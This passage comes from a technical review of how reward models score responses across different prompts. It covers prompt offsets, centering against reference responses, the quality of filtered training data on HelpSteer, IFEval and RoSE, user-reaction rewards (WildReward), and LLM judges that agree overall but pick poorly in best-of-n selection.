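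These results are consistent with prompt-template bias. But responses to one prompt share a topic and a level of difficulty as well as a format, and neither dataset varies these separately. A preference that depends only on the response would also make scores cluster by prompt. For example, if a reward model scores step-by-step answers highly under any prompt, prompts that call for such answers will have high mean scores. Scoring limericks and prose paragraphs on several topics under one instruction would separate format from topic.

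### Wrong prompts lower the scores

The models take the prompt into account. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also scored each HelpSteer2 response under prompts it was not written for, and measured how much its score changed, in standard deviations of the original scores.

| Replacement prompt | Change in score, six models | Original prompt scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| Four random prompts | 1.09 to 3.65 lower | 88 to 99% (chance 20%) |
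| Four prompts with similar wording | 1.19 to 3.38 lower | 90 to 98% (chance 20%) |
| Three related tasks | 1.08 to 2.55 lower | 94 to 97% (chance 25%) |
| Three paraphrases | 0.12 to 0.23 in either direction | not measured |

A language model wrote the paraphrases and the related tasks, which stay near the original subject but ask for something else. Paraphrases had little effect, so rewording alone does not explain the large drops. More demanding replacements had smaller effects. When the new prompt asked for only part of the original question, the score fell by 0.70 to 1.29 standard deviations, and the original prompt scored highest 69 to 79 per cent of the time.

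The drop also depends on whether the input includes the end-of-response marker. Without it, the drop under random prompts shrank from 3.16 to 0.51 standard deviations for Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B. A developer who accidentally leaves out the marker could wrongly conclude that the prompt barely affects a model's scores.

These drops are compatible with Mao and colleagues' finding that reward gaps stayed centred on their original values under random prompts. Suppose two responses score 5 and 3 under their own prompt and 1 and −1 under a wrong one. Each score has fallen by 4, but the gap is still 2. So a model can give both responses lower scores for being off topic and still rank them by qualities unrelated to the new prompt.

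In practice, the gaps in these six models mostly did not persist. On HelpSteer2, when people rated one response to a prompt one standard deviation above the other, Skywork-Llama scored it 0.46 standard deviations higher under the original prompt but only 0.06 higher under random prompts. Tulu-3 had the smallest decline, from 0.30 to 0.23. On HelpSteer, three of the models tended to score the better-rated response lower under a wrong prompt, perhaps because a specific answer looks more out of place than a vague one. These results and those of Mao and colleagues can both be right, because Mao and colleagues tested a different model on data it had trained on and measured the gaps themselves rather than their relation to ratings.

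### What length, ratings and embeddings explain

Responses to the same prompt may get similar scores because they are similar in length. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the part of each score that response length could predict and recalculated the prompt's share on HelpSteer2. It fell from 0.51 to 0.46 for ArmoRM and by less for the other reward models.

Removing the effect of the complexity and verbosity ratings together changed the shares by no more than 0.02. Complexity was another good candidate for explaining the shares because the human ratings of it cluster strongly by prompt. If reward models gave complex answers higher scores, answers to prompts that call for complexity would score higher on average.

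Removing all five attributes that people rated (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) raised the shares by 0.01 to 0.10, because the ratings accounted for more of the variance within prompts (31 to 42 per cent) than of the variance between them (6 to 33 per cent). For example, a model with a variance of 1 within prompts and 1 between them has a share of 0.5. Removing 40 per cent of the within-prompt variance and 10 per cent of the between-prompt variance leaves 0.6 and 0.9, which raises the share to 0.6.

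The broadest test used four kinds of statistical model to predict scores from simple text features and embeddings of the responses (lists of numbers that summarise a text's content). On prompts not used in training, the models explained 7 to 35 per cent of the variance, and the prompt's share of the remaining variance was still 0.26 to 0.55. This is only weak evidence against broad topic or surface style alone as the explanation, because the models learned from about 500 prompts and could easily have missed a pattern that a reward model learned from far more data.

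### Predicting the average score from the prompt

The prompt alone partly predicts how high its responses will score. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. Five language models from the Llama and Gemma families each wrote 32 responses to every prompt. Three reward models, all trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, scored the responses, and the value to predict was the average of the 32 scores.

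The predictor was a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in an embedding of the prompt, with a penalty on large weights. It was fitted on half the prompts and tested on the other half. The table gives R², the fraction of the variation that the predictions explain. Each range covers the five language models. A negative value means the predictions did worse than always guessing the average.

| Prompts | OpenAssistant | GRM-2B | InternLM-7B |
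|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.44 |
| Coding | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.36 |
| Mathematics | 0.19 to 0.34 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Instruction following | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.09 to 0.19 | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| General chat | 0.39 to 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

Part of the overall accuracy comes from telling the four categories apart, and the results within a category are mostly lower. Hasanaliyev and colleagues call the precision remarkable, a description that fits the OpenAssistant model better than it fits InternLM on mathematics or instruction following. A similar predictor in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study explained 7 to 31 per cent of the variation in prompt means on HelpSteer2. Their study used far fewer prompts and only two responses to each, so the figures are not directly comparable.

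As Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out, the Bradley–Terry loss does not guarantee that any of this would be predictable. Their results show that prompt offsets are not arbitrary in practice, or at least do not outweigh everything else. They offer two explanations, which they call speculation. One is that preference data contain many prompts with few responses each, which may push a network towards one scale for all prompts. The other is that reward models may learn that some responses, such as refusals, deserve a low score under any prompt.

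The results are relevant to Prompt Bias Calibration, whose second head is also a linear predictor of a prompt's average score. Even the best predictor here left about 40 per cent of the variation unexplained, so subtracting its output would have removed only part of the differences between prompts. A head that takes the reward model's own vector for the prompt as input, and is trained jointly with the model, might do better.

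However, a prompt's average score can be predictable without being an offset. The predicted score may be low because the reward model lowers the score of every response to the prompt or because the language model will answer it badly, and an accurate prediction raises R² in either case. Hasanaliyev and colleagues' main application avoids this problem. They predict the average score that each of several language models would earn on a prompt, then send the prompt to the one with the highest prediction after allowing for cost. For any two of the language models, the difference between their predictions identified the winner about as well as a classifier trained directly on the outcomes, so the predictions do contain information about which model suits a prompt. But the comparison is always between models answering the same prompt, so the offset cancels, and the method's success doesn't show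 whether a score of 5 on one prompt is better than a score of 3 on another.

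## Choosing training data across prompts

A developer who filters a dataset by reward treats a response that scores 5 on one prompt as better than a response that scores 3 on another. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, subtracting each prompt's mean score before filtering nearly always made the selected data worse. This suggests that the differences between prompts are not only error, because removing error should have improved the selection.

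### Keeping the top 30 per cent

Their protocol, Poolwise, needs a pool of responses to many prompts and a quality label for each response from a source other than the reward model. The reward model scores the pool, the developer keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring responses, and the result is the average label of those responses. The main tests keep 30 per cent of the pool. Poolwise separately reports how the model ranks responses to the same prompt.

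The main pool is the HelpSteer validation data from the previous section. Keeping 30 per cent of its 1,512 responses leaves 454. Selecting them at random would give an average human helpfulness rating of 2.83 on a scale from 0 to 4, while selecting the responses with the highest human ratings would give 3.73.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated each prompt's mean score by having two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each write six reference responses to it. Reference centering subtracts the average score of these twelve references from each candidate's score. The references are not in the pool.

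### An example with three prompts

Suppose a pool has three responses to each of prompts P, Q and R, and the developer keeps three of the nine.

| Response | Human rating | Raw score | Reference mean | Centered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| P2 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| P3 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Q1 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Q2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Q3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
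| R1 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| R2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| R3 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Raw scores keep P1, P2 and P3, whose average rating is 3.67. Centered scores keep R1, Q1 and P1, whose average is 3.00. The order within each prompt is the same in both cases, but Q1 and R1 have replaced two better responses. The loss equals the fraction of the kept set that changed, times the difference in rating between the newcomers and the responses they displaced:

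(2/3) × (2.5 − 3.5) = −0.67.

Centering would help if raters had given each prompt's responses 3, 2 and 1. Selecting by raw score would then keep a set with an average rating of 2.0, while selecting by centered score would keep one averaging 3.0. In that case, the high scores for P would be an offset that doesn't reflect better responses. Only outside labels can distinguish the two cases.

### Centering on HelpSteer

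For all six reward models described in the previous section, centering lowered the quality of the kept set.

| Reward model | Mean rating, raw scores | Fraction replaced | Newcomers' rating | Displaced responses' rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.27 | 0.50 | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.24 | 0.50 | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 3.20 | 0.38 | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 |
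| ArmoRM-8B | 3.33 | 0.28 | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 |
| URM-8B | 3.28 | 0.31 | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.31 | 0.23 | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 |

The 95 per cent interval for every change lies below zero. Centering removes about three quarters of Skywork-V2's advantage over random choice and about a seventh of DPA's. The loss also appeared at every other retention rate tested, from 10 to 70 per cent.

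The three models trained on preferences (the first three rows) lost 0.25 points on average, compared with 0.11 for the three trained on ratings. This is surprising because only preference training leaves the offset undetermined, so if those offsets were mostly noise, the preference-trained models should have lost less. However, the comparison is confounded because HelpSteer is among the listed training data for ArmoRM and DPA.

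Centering moved places in the kept set from prompts with good responses to prompts with poor ones. Depending on the model, the third of prompts with the best-rated responses lost 29 to 102 places, and the third with the worst-rated responses gained 28 to 91.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated the best set a developer could keep by choosing only how many responses to take from the top of each prompt's ranking. Sets chosen by raw score fell 0.36 to 0.48 points short of this optimum, which itself fell only 0.035 to 0.055 points short of the 3.73 ceiling. Most of the possible improvement therefore comes from changing how many responses are kept for each prompt. This doesn't show that the models rank well within prompts, because the calculation uses the ratings and can take more responses from the prompts that a model happened to rank correctly.

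An imprecise estimate of the prompt's mean explains some of the loss from centering, but probably not all of it. The loss was 0.19 to 0.30 points when the baseline was the score of one other rated response to the same prompt, and 0.14 to 0.21 points with three other responses. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of responses gives a loss of 0.10 to 0.17 points, if the part caused by imprecision is proportional to the variance of the estimate.

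Centering also lowered the quality of the kept responses when two closed language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, did the scoring. Each model rated every response ten times, and the ratings were averaged. Centering lowered the helpfulness of the kept responses by 0.098 points from 3.23 for Sonnet, and by 0.215 points from 3.26 for Haiku. Both models gave absolute ratings, so the loss is not limited to scores from preference training.

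### Summaries and checkable instructions

Two other pools had different kinds of labels. RoSE has 500 news articles with summaries from eight systems, and its label measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the important content a summary includes. IFEval has 541 instructions with constraints that a program can check, and its label is whether a response meets all the constraints in its instruction. The table shows the change in each average label after centering.

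| Reward model | RoSE, content recall | IFEval, strict compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.025 | −0.096 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.052 | −0.087 |
| Tulu-3-8B | −0.007 | −0.095 |
| ArmoRM-8B | +0.003 | −0.059 |
| URM-8B | −0.024 | −0.101 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | −0.009 | −0.107 |

ArmoRM on summaries is the one exception. Its interval runs from −0.007 to 0.015, so there may be no effect. The same is true of Tulu-3's small loss. Results were worse for every model when summaries from RoSE's own systems served as references.

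IFEval shows why a prompt's level can matter. All six responses passed the check on 218 of the 541 instructions, giving 1,308 passing responses for a kept set of only 974. A scorer that could identify these easy instructions would achieve perfect compliance without ranking any two responses to the same instruction. Centering removes the information needed to identify them. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote both candidates and references here, so the reference mean probably tracked each instruction's difficulty closely.

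### The choice of reference model

Subtracting the mean reward of the reference responses cancels the prompt offset, as contrastive rewards do in policy training. But the mean also depends on how good those responses are, so a candidate scores higher whenever the reference model answers badly. In the example, R1 ranked first because it beat poor references by 1.5 points.

The size of the loss on HelpSteer depends on which model wrote the references. With only the six Qwen references, the kept sets were 0.026 to 0.092 points worse than with all twelve. With only the six Llama references, they ranged from 0.035 points worse to 0.044 better. Six references from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, gave the smallest loss for every reward model: 0.26 points for Skywork-V2 and 0.02 for DPA, where it may be zero. The Qwen and Llama references were also much longer than the candidates, with medians of 145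 and 169 words against 60, so centering may also have subtracted a reward for length.

Instead of removing the reference mean μ altogether, a developer can fit its weight:

predicted rating = a + b_W (r − μ) + b_B μ.

When b_W is positive, equal weights give the same order as the raw scores, and b_B = 0 gives the same order as the centered scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted the weights on half the prompts and selected responses from the other half. The selected sets differed from those chosen by raw score by −0.011 to +0.018 points, with no clear improvement for any model. For the two Skywork models, selecting responses with a predictor that used only prompt-level information gave better sets (3.05 and 3.15) than using only the centered score (2.94 and 2.95).

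Raw scores may still be hard to compare across datasets. A cut-off that kept 30 per cent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 per cent of those in the other half. For five of the six models, it kept 46 to 60 per cent of the responses in HelpSteer2. Some of this increase may be justified, since the accepted HelpSteer2 responses had similar average ratings to those accepted in the first half of HelpSteer.

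### Training on the prompt's mean rating

Centering changes finished scores. To find out whether training can improve the prompt level, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski varied one term of the squared-error loss. As explained earlier, that loss consists of an error within the prompt and the squared distance between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating. They trained models with three versions of the second term:

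- the correct mean rating for each prompt
- mean ratings shuffled among the prompts
- no mean term, which leaves only the error within the prompt

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. Each version was trained with five random seeds. The test pool had 1,123 new prompts. Pair accuracy in the table is the fraction of pairs of responses to the same prompt that the model ranked in the same order as the raters.

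| Mean target | Kept set, 1.7B | Pair accuracy, 1.7B | Kept set, 0.6B | Pair accuracy, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.345 | 0.753 | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| Shuffled | 3.234 | 0.747 | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| None | 3.226 | 0.761 | 3.202 | 0.742 |

The correct targets gave the best kept set for every seed at both sizes, by 0.10 to 0.12 points. But the models without a mean term had the highest pair accuracy, so a developer choosing by pair accuracy would have picked the wrong model for this task.

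Random selection from this pool gives 2.85, so models that never saw a mean rating achieved more than three quarters of the gain from the correct targets. Part of that gain comes from ranking responses well within prompts. But the result is also consistent with the idea that features which distinguish good from bad responses to one prompt also help to compare responses to different prompts.

Shuffling the targets has an effect similar to centering. The shuffled targets are unrelated to the prompts, so a model's best prediction for a new prompt is the overall average. In a parallel experiment with pairs of responses, the between-prompt share of the 1.7B model's scores was 0.20 with shuffled means, 0.33 with correct means and 0.46 without a mean term. The squared-sum penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues also pulls the scores for all prompts towards one level, so it could harm pooled selection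 in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The parallel experiment trained on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs and also included Bradley–Terry models. Selecting from the HelpSteer validation pool, the 1.7B models kept sets with these average ratings:

| Training | Kept set | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct means | 3.222 | 0.681 |
| No mean term | 3.162 | 0.650 |
| Shuffled means | 3.144 | 0.664 |
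| Bradley–Terry | 3.042 | 0.668 |

The correct-mean models also had the best pair accuracy here, which could account for some of their lead. To check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the models on best-of-four selection, where the prompt level has no influence. Their lead over Bradley–Terry training was 0.180 points in pooled selection but 0.016 in best-of-four, so nearly all of it depends on comparisons between prompts. Their lead over the models without a mean term was 0.060 points in pooled selection and 0.043 in best-of-four, so better ranking within prompts may explain much of it.

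The correct means helped even though HelpSteer2 ratings hardly cluster by prompt. A pair of responses rated 4 and 4 has the same gap as a pair rated 1 and 1, so the model can learn that the first pair is better only from the mean. The mean therefore carries information about the quality of particular responses, even if no prompt is consistently easier than another.

The settings may have favoured the correct-mean version, because Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tuned them for that version and reused them for the shuffled and no-mean versions. They tuned Bradley–Terry training separately, but for pair accuracy rather than for pooled selection.

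### Learning from users' reactions

Mean ratings require someone to grade responses, but *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from what users wrote next in real conversations with a chatbot. A language model sorted these follow-up messages by level of satisfaction. Removing the neutral ones left about 186,000 responses, labeled from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction).

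The reward model learns to predict the probabilities that a response's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected label. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8. Each label rates a single response on a common scale, so the loss depends on the prompt's level, as it does with ordinary ratings.

To test whether scores were comparable across prompts, Peng and colleagues used 948 held-out responses that users had accepted or rejected. They measured how often an accepted response scored higher than a rejected one from anywhere in the set. WildReward did clearly better than several models trained on preference pairs. But the test labels came from the same kind of conversations and almost the same labelling procedure as WildReward's training data, which gave it an advantage.

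On HelpSteer, that advantage disappeared. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the set selected with the 8-billion-parameter WildReward had an average rating of 3.24, below those for four of the six other models. Centering lowered WildReward's average by 0.165 points. Its prompt level thus contains useful information about helpfulness, but no more than the prompt levels of models not trained for comparability. User satisfaction may also differ from an annotator's idea of helpfulness.

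The common scale sets the level of the scores, but the accuracy of that level depends on the satisfaction labels, which can be biased themselves. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request, so Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases and corrected about 572 labels. Without this correction, the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model chose a proper refusal over a harmful answer 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90.4 per cent with it.

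Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train a policy, which averaged 62.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 60.4 for a policy trained with ArmoRM. This result doesn't show whether WildReward's scores are comparable across prompts, because each training pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to one prompt.

### Judges that agree overall but choose poorly

A judge whose scores agree well with reference labels across prompts can still choose poorly among responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels from an earlier evaluation project. But when the judge picked the best of four responses, it achieved only 21 per cent of the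 improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would achieve. It found the best response 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choice.

Most of the overall agreement was agreement about prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent of the variance in the labels. After Landesberg removed each prompt's mean from both, the correlation was 0.27. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the agreement between and within prompts, and these figures give the part from within prompts:

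√(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.06.

The other 0.41 comes from prompt means. A judge that cannot rank responses to the same prompt could therefore still reach an overall correlation of 0.41, and one that ranks them perfectly would reach only about 0.63.

Ties added to the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in two thirds of the pairs within a prompt. In a separate test with two responses at a time, asking GPT-5 directly which was better raised the captured improvement from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. Landesberg then compared five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

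| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Improvement captured, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher for every judge. It ranked the five judges almost correctly, so it has some use for choosing between them, but it overstates how well each one picks a response. The choice of candidate responses affects all these figures. In the main test, two of the four responses came from the same model with the same instructions. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the improvement captured rose to 67.2 per cent.

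Landesberg is right that agreement about prompt means does not help with best-of-n. Pooled selection, however, benefits from good comparisons both within and between prompts. The same GPT-5 scores might therefore work better for filtering a dataset than for choosing one of four answers, provided the labels' prompt means reflect real quality.

### Why policy training can still subtract the mean

These results are consistent with using a baseline in policy training. Policy training only has to compare responses to the same prompt, so group baselines can safely subtract the prompt's mean, even if that mean is a perfect measure of quality. In pooled selection, the mean helps determine how many responses each prompt contributes, so subtracting it discards information.

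How much information it discards depends on what the mean contains. Suppose a prompt's mean score is m = q̄ + c, where q̄ is the real average quality of its responses and c is an unrelated bias. The best linear estimate of q̄ gives m the weight

var(q̄) / (var(q̄) + var(c)).

If quality and bias vary equally, the weight is one half. Full centering sets the weight to zero, which is right only if prompts don't differ in quality. On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried subtracting from 0 to 100 per cent of the reference mean, in steps of 10 per cent. The best amount was zero for every model, except for Tulu-3 on one half of the prompts, where it was 10 per cent.

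HelpSteer2 allows a partial check, because its human ratings barely differ between prompts on average. Subtracting the score of the other response to the same prompt slightly raised the correlation between scores and ratings for four of the six models. On HelpSteer, the same kind of subtraction lowered the correlation for all six. But even on HelpSteer2, the average rating of the responses kept fell by 0.01 to 0.24 points. With two responses per prompt, this method keeps only the higher-scoring one, even when both deserve a rating of 4.

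The differences between prompts' average scores also contain some bias. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts by length, all 17 scorers they tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings of the two groups differed by only 0.05, which may be due to chance. Filtering by raw score would thus tend to discard responses to long prompts for no good reason. A developer could correct this prompt-length bias without removing every difference between prompts.

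Prompt Bias Calibration, described earlier, subtracts its estimated offset for policy training. The Poolwise results aren't evidence against that use, but they suggest caution about filtering a dataset with the calibrated scores.

### Models trained on the selected data

A better-rated dataset is useful only if it produces a better model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a training pool once by raw scores and once by centered scores, and the two resulting sets shared less than half of their contents. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO. Both versions won 50 to 51 per cent of comparisons with the model before DPO, and two language-model judges found no difference between the two versions.

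The test was too weak to show that the choice of data doesn't matter. Training had little measurable effect with either set, and the judges were unreliable. In the runs that updated only a small set of added weights, the judges gave the same verdict on at most 27 per cent of prompts when the order of the two answers was reversed.

The evidence on selection also has limits. The HelpSteer results for released models rest on 378 prompts, and only one annotator rated each response. In one analysis, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose among nine scorers by the quality of the set each scorer kept rather than its accuracy within prompts. This improved selection on new prompts by 0.04 points, but the gain disappeared when they excluded the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating.

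A high average rating may not be the right goal for training data either. Selecting by raw score favours prompts that existing models already answer well, but a policy may learn more from the others. The ByteDance team described earlier instead trained on the prompts with the lowest scores. To compare these strategies, a researcher would need to train policies on each selection and test them on both easy and hard prompts.
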